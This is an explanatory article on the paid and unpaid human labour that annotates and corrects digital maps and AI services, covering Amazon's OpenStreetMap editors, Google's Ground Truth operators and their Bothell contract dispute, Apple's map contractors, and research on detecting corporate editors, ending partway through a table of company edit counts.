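# Human annotation and correction behind digital maps and AI services, and what skilled and cheap labelling cost

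## What human annotation and correction are, and who does them

Digital maps and AI services depend on people who annotate data and correct what software gets wrong. Annotation, also called labelling, means attaching a judgment to a piece of data: a road's speed limit, the outline of a pedestrian in a photograph, a grade for a chatbot's answer. Correction means changing what software or an earlier source produced, before or after users see it. Map operators earn a wage for editing a company's map database from a desk. Crowd workers take small tasks through an online platform and are paid per task, usually without having to prove any special training. Firms also hire expert annotators, such as physicians or mathematicians, for their knowledge. *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), from Germany's development agency GIZ, describes the people behind AI as a hidden workforce whose labour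 is "indispensable yet systematically undervalued".

### From a forbidden left turn to an edit

Drivers who deliver for Amazon in Germany navigate with data from OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers and companies edit together. The route sometimes tells a driver to turn left where a street sign forbids it. The roads may be drawn correctly, but the database is missing a turn restriction, a record that rules out one movement from one road into another. Nobody sees these records until the routing goes wrong. Google's maps rely on similar hidden data, and according to Madrigal's *How Google Builds Its Maps* (2012), the best way to check whether a left turn was allowed was still to have a person look at the sign.

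When the driver reports the problem, Amazon's software turns the report into a task and queues it for an editing team in India, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Organised Editing/Activities/Amazon*. An editor opens the location and looks for evidence, first in public sources and then, if doubt remains, in licensed private images. If the evidence confirms the report, the editor adds the restriction. Colleagues check the edit, and another group audits a random sample of the checked work.

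The hard part of correcting a map is finding out what the road signs say. In a forum post, *Use of private information to improve road attributes in Germany*, Amazon told German mappers that its editors had been unable to fix the reported fault in 90% of cases because they lacked street images or other accurate information from the ground. Amazon therefore signed a contract with CycloMedia, a firm that photographs streets in 360-degree panoramas at five-metre intervals. Only 14% of those images dated from 2019 or later, Amazon's cut-off for a direct edit. Where the images were older, the editors would leave a note on the map and ask local volunteers to confirm what was there.

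Editors can also misread the evidence. In *Impossible left turn in Midvale*, a post on the forum of the navigation app Waze, a driver using the name JimThePurple reported that a new concrete curb blocked a left turn. The editor who replied began disabling the southbound left turn, but the curb blocked the northbound one. A wrong street name on the map had probably added to the confusion. The driver clarified the directions, and the editor changed the restrictions to match. One of Amazon's editors made a similar mistake by taking a lane marking on a satellite image as proof of one-way traffic. An Amazon reviewer acknowledged the error in a comment on OpenStreetMap, confirmed that the edit was gone and passed the lesson on to the editor.

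### Where people enter

Repairing live maps is only one kind of work that people do behind maps and AI services. In *The trainer, the verifier, the imitator*, Tubaro, Casilli and Coville (2020) studied platforms, AI companies and workers in France in 2017 and 2018, and sorted the small paid tasks they found into AI preparation, AI verification and AI impersonation. Maps need a fourth category, maintenance. A quick way to tell the four apart is to ask what would happen if the workers stopped working.

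Many models would not exist if nobody made training data. In supervised learning, a program infers a rule from examples that pair an input with the right answer. To teach it to recognise dogs, somebody has to tag many pictures as "dog" or "other", and the program can then classify untagged pictures. *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility* (Williams and Miceli, 2023) describes tasks in which workers also supply the raw material, by recording themselves reading aloud or uploading selfies and photographs of their own rooms. An early Google Maps algorithm drew buildings as shapeless blobs, so the company had its data operations team trace common building outlines by hand and trained a new model on the tracings. According to *Google Maps 101* (Lookingbill and Russell, 2019), this let Google map as many buildings in one year as it had in the previous ten.

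Once a model exists, people grade what it produces. They check whether a voice assistant understood a request, or judge a chatbot's answers so that its developer can refine them. Rani and Dhir, economists and labour specialists at the International Labour Organization (ILO), point out in *The Artificial Intelligence illusion* that even sophisticated language models rely heavily on people who do this work. If the graders stopped, the service would keep running, but its maker would know less about how well it worked and would lose one means of improving it. Grading overlaps with producing training data, because developers often feed the grades back into the model. Tubaro and colleagues treat their categories as poles of a continuum because of similar cases.

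Work during a live transaction is different because a worker's absence is noticed within minutes. Some virtual assistants have handed meeting scheduling to a person when the software had trouble. Pendergrast's *Performing Automation* mentions the remote human assistants who help "self-driving" cars. Williams and Miceli cite research on workers in Madagascar who watch security-camera feeds day and night and pick out anomalies. The seller describes the cameras as intelligent. "Impersonation" fits the Madagascar case well but the cars less well, because a remote assistant who guides a car past an obstacle need not pretend to be software.

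A map without maintenance would still work at first but would become a little less accurate every month. Plantin's *Google Maps as Cartographic Infrastructure* traces how public participation in Google's map shifted from making the map to maintaining a database. A user who gets bad directions can flag the faulty step and choose a reason from a list, such as "Can't turn because the road is restricted" (Google, *Report incorrect driving directions to your business*). Staff review what users send in and publish it if they are confident that it matches the real world. Lookingbill and Russell credit the same data operations team with correcting the map and tracing buildings for the model, so one worker may well do both.

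Tubaro and colleagues think AI production will still need people as the software improves, and they call small paid tasks a structural part of it. They draw on what the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computational social scientist Siddharth Suri named the paradox of automation's last mile, in which each advance in automation creates new residual tasks for people. Their evidence includes 908 questionnaires from workers on one French platform, company materials, and a few interviews with clients and platform owners. It is good evidence of where people worked in 2018, but it cannot show that the demand will last, and the forecast relies on supervised learning's need for labels. For building outlines, by contrast, a trained model took over much of the tracing. Demand for maintenance seems more likely to last, because roads will keep changing however good the software gets, though it is an open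 question whether a person must notice the changes.

### Who employs whom

The firm that owns the map or the model is the client. It often buys the work from a vendor, a company that supplies annotators or their output, and the vendor may hand part of the job to a subcontractor, which finds the workers. The chain is short for Google Maps. Cognizant, an outsourcing company, employs the workers who update the map's routes and destinations from an office in Bothell, near Seattle. Alphabet Workers Union's *Google Maps Contract Workers in Bothell, WA say NO to RTO* (2022) reports that more than 123 of them signed a letter asking Cognizant to keep the option of working from home. Google's own staff had a three-day office week at the time, but Fortune (2022) explained that the policy did not cover other companies' employees.

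Longer chains are common in AI. Microsoft's in-house platform for small tasks, the Universal Human Relevance System, is one of the larger clients of Clickworker, a German platform, so a person who logs in to Clickworker may be two steps away from the company that wants the answer. Tubaro and colleagues describe other arrangements in which one firm manages the workers and an allied firm sells the result to AI developers. They found that AI companies were often unwilling or unable to disclose their use of human workers, and that the workers did not always know what their tasks were for.

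A worker's conditions depend on who the contract is with. The client's own employees have the client's terms and can take a complaint to the firm that designs the work. Outsourced staff also have an employer, the vendor. For *A typology of artificial intelligence data work*, Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2024) visited three centres of one such vendor in Kenya and Uganda and conducted 46 interviews with workers and managers. Vendors of this kind run ordinary offices with a management hierarchy, and their staff may stay for years. These vendors tend to charge more than platforms do, but they give the client direct contact with the people in charge, a better guarantee of quality and a level of information security that a platform cannot offer.

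People paid by the task usually have no employer. The platform posts an open call, and anyone eligible can take the job. Workers are legally independent contractors, without the protections of an employment contract. The best-known platform of this type is Amazon Mechanical Turk, which Amazon built to remove duplicates from its own catalogue and then opened to outside customers. It is named after the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing "automaton" with a human player hidden inside. In 2006 Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, described the service as "microwork", in which a customer might pay someone a penny to say whether a photograph shows a human.

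The way annotators are hired doesn't show how skilled they are. An ILO survey that Rani and Dhir cite found that many crowd workers hold bachelor's or postgraduate degrees, often in science or engineering, but spend their time on routine tasks that make little use of them. A platform that sends simple tasks to an anonymous crowd may never learn what skills its workers have. Because "crowd worker" describes how someone is hired and "expert annotator" describes why, the same person can be either at different times, for very different pay.

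### Ghost work, heteromation and fauxtomation

Critics of this arrangement have coined several terms for it that mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably.

Gray and Suri use "ghost work", the title of their 2019 book, to mean the human labour that powers apps, websites and AI systems and that users find hard to see. Because this includes moderating social media and answering customers' chat messages, Muldoon and colleagues prefer the narrower term "AI data work" for preparing and checking datasets and model outputs. Gray and Suri emphasise most that the conditions of employment are opaque and that the workers are hidden.

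Hamid Ekbia and Bonnie Nardi, two scholars of computing and society, use the term "heteromation" for computer-mediated labour that produces value for a company and brings the person who does it little or no money. In *Automation and Heteromation*, Nardi and Ekbia (2017) include Mechanical Turk tasks, online reviews, citizen science and scanning one's own groceries. They contrast heteromation with older automation, which tried to keep people out of the system at nearly every point, and argue in *Heteromation and its (dis)contents* that newer systems push critical tasks onto their users. This labour need not be hidden; shoppers at a self-checkout, for example, know that they are doing the scanning.

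In Logic Magazine's *The Automation Charade* (2018), the writer and filmmaker Astra Taylor proposed the word "fauxtomation" for processes that their promoters present as automatic although people still do the work. One of her examples is the self-service kiosk at McDonald's, which a former chief executive of the company held up as a machine replacing workers. Customers key in the orders that cashiers used to key in, and employees still carry the meals to the tables. Taylor says that fauxtomation by definition aims to disguise the real character of the work. The kiosk fits that definition slightly awkwardly, since everyone in the restaurant can watch the work being done and only the label "automation" disguises it.

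The forbidden left turn in Germany shows how the three terms differ. The editor in India does ghost work, at least in the broad sense, because the driver who benefits will probably never learn that the editor exists. A volunteer who goes out to check the sign after reading Amazon's note is doing heteromated labour, for which Amazon pays nothing. The volunteer also gets a better map, a benefit that can easily be overlooked in a theory centred on extraction. The case is not fauxtomation, because Amazon has publicly listed its editors' user names and tags their edits so that other mappers can recognise them. It would become fauxtomation if the company advertised a map that corrected itself.

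The difference between work that someone conceals and work that people merely fail to notice matters for judging any claim of automation. The people in Madagascar who monitor cameras are concealed, since the customer believes that software does the job. Google's data operations team is only unnoticed. The company described it on its blog, with a photograph, but most people who use the map have never read the post. Visitors who pick out images to prove that they are not robots are an in-between case, since they know they are doing something but most do not know that their clicks may train a model.

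It is also easy to overstate how often companies pass off human labour as AI. Williams and Miceli cite an investment firm's finding that 40% of 2,830 supposed AI start-ups in Europe showed no evidence of using AI, and take it as a sign of how common the practice is. But a company without AI may just be running ordinary software, so the figure is better evidence of inflated marketing than of hidden human labour.

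Telling customers the truth about who does the work ends the concealment but may do nothing for the workers, as Williams and Miceli themselves stress. Google wrote openly about the people behind its maps in 2019. In 2022, contract workers on the same maps told Cognizant that many of them could not afford to live near the office, with petrol at about $5 a gallon and rents in Bothell so high.

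## How staff editors build and repair commercial maps

The contract workers in Bothell work near the end of a process that starts with other people's maps. When Google Maps launched in 2005, it displayed road data from public agencies and mapping companies such as Tele Atlas and Navteq. In 2008 Google started Ground Truth, a programme to build its own maps. Plantin says its engineers compared using suppliers' data to renting videos, and making their own maps to running a film studio. Google could now correct a road without waiting for a supplier, but it also had to find the errors itself.

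### From census data to a finished road

Ground Truth starts its map of a country with data from outside Google. In the United States Google began with TIGER, the Census Bureau's digital map of roads, and elsewhere it looked for data that it could get full rights to and then improve. By 2019 it had more than 1,000 outside sources, from Mexico's national statistics institute to single municipalities and housing developers, and Lookingbill and Russell write that its teams vet each one. *How Google Builds Its Maps* reports that some roads in the TIGER data were slightly askew and some details did not match the real streets, though the data looked great at first glance to Madrigal, who watched the process at Google's offices in Mountain View in 2012.

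The next step is conflation, which means merging several sources so that one can correct another. Michael Weiss-Malik, the engineering director for Ground Truth, gave software developers an example, reported in CBS News' *With Ground Truth, Google marries virtual world with the real*. A government file might list a street as two-way, while location data from Android phones suggests that cars move along it in only one direction. This does not prove the street is one-way, since drivers may just have little reason to go the other way, so an operator looks for a sign in photographs taken by Google's Street View camera cars.

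Operators also trace roads, lakes and park boundaries directly from satellite and aerial photographs. Nick Volmar, a Ground Truth operator, wrote in Google's *Making of Maps* (2014) that one of his favourite projects was adding golf courses, down to the individual holes. Operators use Street View for details that aren't visible from above, such as the name of a restaurant or the direction each lane leads. Some of this work responds to complaints, but Volmar's team also looked for changes, such as roads that would close for Labor Day, new housing developments in Texas and streets that Danish towns had renamed.

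By 2012 Google's software could extract street names and addresses from photographs and recognise the logos of chains such as Kentucky Fried Chicken. Google said it knew exactly where to look in its images for 6 million businesses and 20 million addresses. Soon afterwards Weiss-Malik added lane markings to the list of things image processing could find. People did the work the software could not. Plantin describes staff who went through images one by one, clicking yes or no to say whether each showed an address. Google also put pictures of house numbers into reCAPTCHA, the test that asks website visitors to prove they are human, and visitors typed out the numbers without pay.

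Hand editing comes last, in Atlas, a program Google built for its own operators. When an operator hovers over a road, a bubble shows a fisheye Street View image of that spot. Volmar, who demonstrated the program to Madrigal, used about twenty-five keyboard shortcuts to switch between data layers, at a speed that reminded Madrigal of professional StarCraft players.

One complaint they looked at that day was that a new rural roundabout was missing from the map. The satellite photograph was too old to show it, but a Street View car had recently driven through, and the record of its path traced the new road perfectly. Volmar drew the roundabout and connected it to the surrounding roads. With three people watching, he hurried, and the circle came out uneven. When Madrigal looked back a few minutes later, Volmar had redrawn it precisely and improved a few other things nearby.

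The repair was quick because a car had already passed and collected the evidence. Otherwise Volmar would have had only a complaint and an outdated photograph, roughly the position Amazon's editors were in with their German turn restrictions. In some circumstances Google sends a camera car back to take new pictures, an expensive remedy that Amazon lacked.

Weiss-Malik told Madrigal that mapping a country takes hundreds of operators. Madrigal concluded that Google's computers were endlessly repeating judgments that a person had already made. This describes turn restrictions well, since somebody reads a sign once and routing software then applies the restriction to every trip. It fits building outlines less well, because a model trained on the operators' tracings then drew buildings that no operator had traced.

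Speed limit updates are a more recent example of work divided between software and staff. When Google suspects that a limit has changed, it compares official data with recent Street View images. If it has no recent images, it asks for a picture of that stretch from partner companies that already photograph roads, for instance to improve delivery routes. Google then uses AI and "help from our operations team" to find the sign and extract the number. In Britain, some of the footage comes from drivers' dashboard cameras, 9to5Google reported. Google introduced the method in a post titled *How AI and imagery build a self-updating map*. The title overstates the automation, though the post itself mentions the operations team. The Decoder also reported that the process was not completely automatic.

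### Which complaints reach an editor

In 2012 Google received several thousand error reports a day, and its team tried to deal with most of the fixable ones within minutes. Twelve years later, former staff in India gave a gloomier account in interviews with The Core, an Indian news site, for *Why Google Maps Goes Haywire On Indian Roads* (Anup, 2024).

Ashish Nair, whom Google had hired to coach map operators, said that "a very complicated AI-driven tasking system" sifts thousands of complaints a day from users and traffic police. He said it selects which ones to forward to the contractors who edit the map, mainly by how many people use the road. Nair thought a temporary closure on a popular road would appear on the map in one to two weeks, and sometimes in less than two or three days. On a quieter road, even in a city, it would probably take a month, and some village roads might never get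 an update.

Sravan Manchiraju, a former operator, described a ranking by type of road, with five levels:

| Priority | Type of road |
|---|---|
| 1 | National highways |
| 2 | State highways |
| 3 | District roads |
| 4 | Municipal roads |
| 5 | Countryside roads |

Operators had to check the top routes for changes at least monthly or quarterly, even if no one had complained. This ranking by road type will often agree with Nair's ranking by traffic, but a crowded city street can carry more traffic than a remote highway and still be ranked at level four. Neither Nair nor Manchiraju explained how the two rankings were used together. Perhaps operators used traffic to rank complaints and road type to schedule routine checks.

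Fixing the busiest roads first is a sensible way to use limited staff time if the aim is to mislead as few drivers as possible. Nair contrasted roads that millions of people use every day with roads that only thousands use. An error on a road with a thousand daily users would have to stand for almost three years to affect as many trips as the same error would affect in one day on a road with a million.

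But this arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. A driver who takes the wrong highway exit loses a few minutes. In September 2023 the family of an American man who had died in a fall from a collapsed bridge sued Google for negligence, claiming that Google Maps had directed him over it. The bridge had collapsed a decade earlier. Such a bridge could easily rank low on traffic because local drivers know to avoid it. A system that also weighed how much harm an error could do would move such cases up the queue. Nair said "mostly" popularity, so Google may already give some weight to harm.

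Traffic also affects whether Google learns of an error at all. A village road has fewer drivers to complain and fewer phones whose movements could contradict a bad record. The evidence it does produce also waits longer for review.

People who live on such roads are affected most, but drivers on major roads are also affected when the app offers them a shortcut. As Anup points out, the app is then sending them from a road that editors check often to one that they may hardly ever check. A traveller named Nivedya, trying to catch a flight from Thiruvananthapuram, followed a shortcut down a dark, potholed road that ended at the airport's rear wall. In principle, routing software could treat a rarely checked road as risky and offer it only when it would save a lot of time.

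Publicity seems to help get map errors fixed. In January 2024 an SUV driver in Tamil Nadu ended up on a flight of stairs, and Google told The Core that it had updated the route after learning of the issue.

Operators also struggle with places they don't know. Ajay Bulusu, a former associate program manager for Google Maps, said that Google centralises the work, so a contractor in Hyderabad may edit any country that Google covers. Even in India, according to Manchiraju, poor signage can leave operators guessing when they label small streets. MapmyIndia, a domestic competitor, has a dedicated team that adds news such as police posts about closures to its data, its chief executive told The Core. This local attention probably helps, although he is not a neutral source.

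Nair said Google had about 6,000 map operators in India. The Core sent Google detailed questions and asked it to verify what the three men had said. Google replied with a general statement that neither confirmed nor disputed the tasking system, the priority levels, the delays or the 6,000 operators. Google listed sources including satellite imagery, Street View, third-party data and a community of more than 60 million contributors, and said that it gets information on closures from traffic police in multiple cities. It acknowledged that "there remains work to do". The account therefore rests on what former staff remember, and the delays are one man's estimates. Still, Nair and Manchiraju had different jobs, and both described a system that prioritises major roads.

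### What users do for nothing

In 2008, the year Ground Truth began, Google released Map Maker, which let anyone add roads, street names and places to its map. It eventually covered 200 countries, and Weiss-Malik said that the public had mapped most of India. British tennis fans used it to argue over whether a hill near Wimbledon should be labelled Henman Hill or Murray Mound. Google later closed Map Maker, and users now suggest corrections through Google Maps itself.

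Plantin explains that the work shifted from drawing maps to correcting them because Google, which had displayed maps that other organisations kept current, now had to maintain its own. A national mapping agency would send out surveyors, but Google turned to its users. Some report errors, and many more contribute without meaning to, because a phone moving along a street confirms that the street exists and shows which way its traffic runs. Paid operators then check the suggested edits against the real world.

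Plantin also argues that corrections come from many sources but end up in a database that one company controls. A better map attracts more users, who supply more corrections and so improve it further. Plantin calls the result "more participatory, but simultaneously more enclosed". People who correct Google Maps improve Google's product and get a free and slightly better map in return, whereas corrections to OpenStreetMap improve data that others can reuse.

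Plantin also thought that the public's role was precarious, because Google would use volunteers only while they were the most efficient way to get a task done and might drop them if it found a better one. So far AI has had nearly the opposite effect. In August 2026 Google announced Tell Maps, which lets people suggest edits by chatting with the app. According to Google, quoted in Schwartz's *Google Tell Maps Is Live* (2026), a user can upload a photo of a shop sign, and the software reads the new opening hours and asks for confirmation before submitting them. Google counts more than 500 million contributors, and its effort to make their unpaid reports easier to send suggests that it still needs them.

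The move from adding content to correcting it also seems never to have been complete, since Tell Maps lets users add new content, such as a tip that there is more parking behind a building. Plantin's claim about who makes the final decision is better supported. Claudia Tomina, who tried the feature as it came out, found that it could not locate a business she wanted to report as nonexistent, and a tip she posted went into review. Darren Shaw, another early commentator, pointed out that people could use the feature to tell Google that a competitor's service was terrible. Every open channel for corrections has this problem, which gives Google a good reason to keep the final decision, whatever one thinks of the enclosure.

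### The dispute in Bothell

*Project Ground Truth*, Goddard's Google presentation on the programme, described the operators as an "internal workforce" and "heavily trained". By 2022 the workforce was no longer entirely internal, and Cognizant employed more than 200 people in Bothell to update Google Maps, at $16 to $28 an hour. According to the Alphabet Workers Union, they updated roads and political borders, worked with emergency call operators to find safe routes for first responders, and published the locations of ballot drop-off boxes during elections.

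The dispute over returning to the office centred on those wages. Cognizant announced on 27 April that its staff would have to work in Bothell five days a week from 6 June. It had hired many of them during the pandemic, and some lived in other states. Hetzner (2022) reported in *Google Maps workers say they can’t afford to return to the office* that Tyler Brown, an operator who earned $19 an hour, lived 73 miles away in Olympia and reckoned that commuting would cost 28% of his wages. Cognizant warned that it would consider staff to have abandoned their jobs if they did not appear within three days of the deadline.

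On the morning of 2 June the workers told management that they planned to strike. Shortly afterwards they had a 90-day reprieve, which moved the date to 6 September. The union described this as a victory in *After Workers Threaten Strike, Google Maps Workers Win Return to Office Extension* (2022). Jonathan Pruiett, one of the analysts, called it a 90-day Band-Aid when he spoke to Hsu (2022), for *The idea of working in the office, all day, every day?*

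The workers could not easily tell whether Google or Cognizant controlled the return to the office. Google said that it had given its vendors in Washington State 90 days' notice of the return and let them decide how to carry it out. Cognizant said that its decisions depended on what its clients needed. The email announcing the reprieve, as the union quotes it, told staff that Cognizant "has been granted a 90-day extension". A company that sets its own office policy would not normally need to be granted an extension, so the wording suggests that someone else, most likely Google, had a say in the date. Outsourced editors can strike against their employer, but the employer may not be free to meet their demands.

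Remote work did not last, at least for newer jobs. *Mapping System Specialist* (2025), a Cognizant advertisement for a job on a Bothell team that keeps map data current, required full-time work on site and limited applications to local candidates. It offered $38 to $40 an hour, but the job was to configure tools and write scripts for the mapping technicians, so the rate does not show that editors' pay had doubled.

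Another Cognizant advertisement, *Mapping Operations Manager*, is for a fully onsite job in Bothell, running a team that handles problems reported by map users. Cognizant would prefer someone who has run large contact-centre operations. It apparently sees map repair as similar to customer service, with a queue of incoming cases and a target for clearing them. This differs from Madrigal's picture of a perfectionist redrawing a circle, but both may be accurate, since Volmar was also working through a queue.

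The size of the Bothell workforce today is unclear. LayoffTracker's *Cognizant Technology Solutions U.S. Corp layoffs in 2023*, a compilation of official notices, lists 93 Cognizant layoffs there in September 2023, but those workers may have had nothing to do with maps.

### Apple's contractors

Apple, which launched its own map in 2012, also relies on vendors. When it opened what it called a development office for maps in Hyderabad, it promised up to 4,000 jobs (Apple, 2016). In the same press release, the chief executive of RMSI, an Indian geospatial company, said RMSI would hire thousands of local people to support the work. Many of the 4,000 jobs were therefore probably with RMSI, though the release did not say so directly.

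A Bloomberg investigation, carried by the Los Angeles Times (2019), described conditions at another Apple site, an Apple Maps office in Sunnyvale, California. The reporter spoke to 14 current and former employees of Apex Systems, a staffing firm that supplied workers for the office. Assignments lasted 12 to 15 months, and almost everyone left by the end of theirs. Workers earned about $25 an hour cleaning up maps and other data, according to Business Insider's *Apple is so secretive that its contractors reportedly work at 'black sites'*, and the office sometimes held 250 people or more. More than a dozen workers quit when Apex cut the maximum paid sick leave from 48 hours a year to 24 with two days' notice, according to 9to5Mac (2019).

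High turnover is a strange choice for work that rewards experience. Volmar had clearly spent thousands of hours on map data, while a full-time worker on a 12-month contract reaches about two thousand before leaving. Apple may have judged that most tasks needed much less skill than Volmar's, or that short contracts were cheaper, but the workers' accounts don't show which.

Apple also used freelancers working outside its offices for some judgments. About five years after its map appeared, French and American technology sites described TryRating, a programme in which freelancers typed in a search, looked at the places Apple Maps returned and answered questions about the names, addresses and pin positions. The pay was 54 cents a task for up to 600 tasks a week, or at most $324 a week, according to Ismail in *Apple is employing ordinary people to help make Maps more accurate*. Someone who needed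 two minutes for each task would have made about $16 an hour and reached the limit after 20 hours. The 200-page guidelines called for careful work, which took longer and so paid less per hour.

Apple collected answers to the same search from many people and looked for a consensus before it changed the map, so it paid for repeated answers instead of training. This method works well when Apple wants to know ordinary people's judgment. For example, someone in France who searches for "Brest" almost certainly wants the French port, but Apple Maps had been returning the city in Belarus. The method works less well for a hidden turn restriction, because many people looking at the same outdated photograph will all miss the same new sign. The freelancers could at least check by any means they liked, including Google's Street View.

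### Editing with AI since 2025

Both companies now use more AI in map editing, and the clearest evidence concerns business listings. Google announced in *New ways we're protecting businesses on Maps* that its Gemini models spot and block bad suggestions for place names before they go live, including social or political commentary "with local nuance". Google wants software for this because of the volume of edits. In 2025, according to PPC Land, users suggested 80 million updates to details such as opening hours, and Google blocked 79 million inaccurate or unverified edits to business profiles. The 80 million may include only suggestions that got through, so we can't infer from these figures that Google rejects nearly everything.

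Google has also changed how it describes the checking of users' edits. In 2019 Lookingbill and Russell wrote that "our team" reviewed what users sent in. In its 2026 Tell Maps announcement, Google wrote that "built-in protection systems" review suggested edits for accuracy. The change may mean that software now does work people used to do, and with hundreds of millions of contributors it would be surprising if people still looked at every suggestion. But the new wording is marketing copy, and the "protection systems" could include people. When Google tested a chatbot for suggesting edits in February 2026, the suggestions still went to Google for review before going live, but Android Authority (2026) did not specify who or what would review them.

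Google reports millions of updates a day to its map of India, and credits them to AI, local teams, partners and users together. If Nair's 6,000 operators made all of these, even two million a day would mean more than 330 each, or about one every minute and a half through an eight-hour shift. Some people could keep up that pace on very simple edits, but drawing a roundabout takes longer, and the operators also work on other countries. Most of the updates are therefore probably small changes that software or partners' data feeds make in bulk, while the operators handle the rest.

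Even then, the operators would still matter. Opening hours are a natural thing to automate first because they are easy to read from a photograph and do little harm if wrong, whereas Google's descriptions of reading speed-limit signs still include the operations team. Counting updates therefore exaggerates how far automation has gone.

The evidence for Apple comes from job advertisements. In *Senior Quality Analyst, Maps Production Team*, Apple sought someone in Hyderabad to check vendors' map data with manual and automated tests and to help audit the vendors. About nine years after the office opened, outside firms were still producing map data and people were still curating some of it by hand. The *Tools and Automation Engineer* (2026) would manage a team of contractors who build and test map-making software. A third advertisement is for an engineer to develop groups of AI agents that reason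 about map data and evaluate and improve themselves, which Apple hopes will raise the data's accuracy. Advertisements show what a company wants to build, which may be far more than it has. But these do show that Apple was hiring for both automation and vendor checks in the same period, with no sign yet that automation had made the checks unnecessary.

### What the companies disclose

Google has published how many Street View images it had collected by 2019 (more than 170 billion), how many outside sources it used, how many people contribute and how many edits it blocked. For the paid editors, the nearest thing to an official figure is Weiss-Malik's "hundreds" for a typical country. A reliable total can't be found by multiplying that by the 50 countries Ground Truth had reached by 2014, which would give well over 10,000 people, because operators in one office edit many countries and a finished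 map presumably needs fewer people than a new one.

Almost everything known about pay and conditions comes from sources other than Apple and Google. The union published the Bothell wages, and reporters found the sick-leave email in Sunnyvale. Cognizant states the pay in its advertisements, as is now common in American job listings, but refers only to "Maps" and never names Google as the client. Apple named RMSI when it opened an office and thanked a state chief minister. In Sunnyvale, by contrast, nobody staffed the reception desk, and managers told workers to walk several blocks before calling a ride home, according to AppleInsider.

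Neither company has given a figure for how long a reported error waits, or for the share of reports that a person ever sees. This secrecy affects anyone who uses the map, whereas secrecy about the editors matters mainly to the editors themselves. When The Core asked about priorities in India, Google did not explain how it ranks roads, so a villager who reports a washed-out bridge cannot tell whether anyone is likely to look at the report.

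## Paid editors, volunteers and software in shared map databases

Nobody outside Google can count the edits its contractors make, but anyone can download the edit history of OpenStreetMap, the shared map that Amazon's editors in India correct for the company's drivers. Whenever mappers save their work, the database stores the edits as a changeset, with a user name, the time, the area covered and a comment. Researchers can therefore measure paid work on this map if they can tell which accounts belong to paid editors.

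Steve Coast founded OpenStreetMap in 2004 because data from the Ordnance Survey, Britain's mapping agency, was too expensive. By 2019 more than 5 million people had registered and over 1 million had edited the map, according to *Corporate Editors in the Evolving Landscape of OpenStreetMap* (Anderson, Sarkar and Palen, 2019). The most active 1.4% of editors had made 90% of the changes. A British non-profit, the OpenStreetMap Foundation, manages the servers and raises funds, but the project pays nobody to map.

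### Why companies pay to edit a free map

OpenStreetMap is free, and a company that finds a mistake in it can fix it at once. Dipto Sarkar, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, said in Bloomberg's *Inside the ‘Wikipedia of Maps,’ Tensions Grow Over Corporate Influence* (2021) that companies fill in the gaps themselves because they need good maps of the places they want to expand into and nobody else offers them.

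The drawback is that competitors get the corrections too. Companies seem to accept this because each badly needs a few particular kinds of map data. Grab, a ride-hailing firm in Southeast Asia, needs its routes to use only legal turns. By March 2020 it had edited over 100,000 turn restrictions in Singapore, 95% of the city's total and 7% of the world's, according to *Curious Cases of Corporations in OpenStreetMap* (2020). Rival taxi apps could use all of them, but Grab does not have to share the location data from its drivers' trips, which its editors use to find faults in the map.

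Tesla got map data without an official editing team. In November 2019 a blog post revealed that the company's cars used OpenStreetMap's parking aisles when their owners summoned them across a car park. In the following days, the average number of newcomers who added parking aisles on their first day of editing rose from 1.5 to 10. This is heteromation in Nardi and Ekbia's sense, although the owners could hope that their cars would reach them more reliably.

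### How researchers find the paid accounts

Anderson and colleagues started with companies' own published lists of user names. They found 954 user names in ten corporate teams, and left out edits that they knew someone had made before or after working for a company. This method rarely mistakes a volunteer for an employee, but it misses every company that doesn't publish a list. It also depends on companies updating their lists when people join or leave.

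Disclosure became more common after November 2018, when the OpenStreetMap Foundation issued its Organised Editing Guidelines, which ask teams to describe their activity and name their mappers. The guidelines are not an enforceable policy, and in a survey the year before, 43% of paid editors had opposed having any policies on editing, compared with 17% of all respondents. Even so, many companies began to have employees name their employer on their user pages. Anderson (2021), in *A 2021 Update on Paid Editing in OpenStreetMap*, searched those pages for phrases such as "I work for Amazon Logistics" and found 95% of the accounts previously tracked by hand. Facebook supported that analysis. The search took much less work than collating lists, but it still relied on people being truthful about their jobs.

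In *An Automated Approach to Identifying Corporate Editing*, Veselovsky, Sarkar and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier to distinguish paid editors from others using measurements of their editing habits. They used 35,479 accounts with more than 50 changesets between 2018 and June 2021, of which 2,393 belonged to people who had disclosed a corporate employer.

The most useful measurement was each account's weekly editing pattern. Corporate editors typically map for five days in a row and then take the weekend off, while volunteers most often map for a single day at a time. OpenStreetMap doesn't record local time, so a working day that starts at nine in Hyderabad appears to start at half past three in the morning. The researchers therefore shifted each account's pattern in time to match the typical corporate pattern as closely as possible, then scored the remaining mismatch.

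They also measured how widely each person mapped by treating the edits as points on a globe and averaging their positions. The average lies near the surface for someone who maps one town and closer to the centre for someone who maps every continent. They examined the words in changeset comments and the choice of editing program as well. Corporate editors made 86% of their edits with JOSM, a program for advanced users, while most volunteers preferred simpler tools.

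The best classifier found 89% of the known corporate editors among accounts held back from training. Known corporate editors made up 78% of the accounts it flagged, and some of the other 22% may also have been corporate editors. On the full set, the classifier flagged 350 accounts that the researchers' own search had not labelled as corporate. Thirty of these people had declared an employer. The rest included United Nations staff, regular humanitarian mappers, and people whose hashtags pointed to Apple or Grab. At least 25 corporate mappers it identified later added their employer to their profiles, which is quite good evidence that the classifier works.

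The classifier detects people who map as if it were their job, so it cannot distinguish a company's editors from the United Nations'. It also tends to miss paid editors who work unusual hours, and it ignores accounts with 50 changesets or fewer. Counting editors by their habits may therefore include people whom no company pays, although a count based on disclosure is probably too low.

### How much of the map companies edit

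The 2019 paper covers edits from 2014 to January 2019. The teams differed enormously in size and output:

| Company | Editors | Kilometres of road edited | Buildings edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 342 | 1,643,000 | 1,156,000 |
| Grab | 124 | 300,000 | 63,000 |
| Amazon | 110 | 120,000 | 1,000 |
| Kaart | 93 | 484,000 | 702,000 |
| Uber | 91 | 32,000 | 349,000 |
| Facebook | 87 | 821,000 | 1,000 |
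| Mapbox | 40 | 1,694,000 | 1,088,000 |
| Telenav | 30 | 336,000 | 5,000 |
| Microsoft | 29 | 458,000 | 52,000 |
| Development Seed | 8 | 62,000 | 269,000 |

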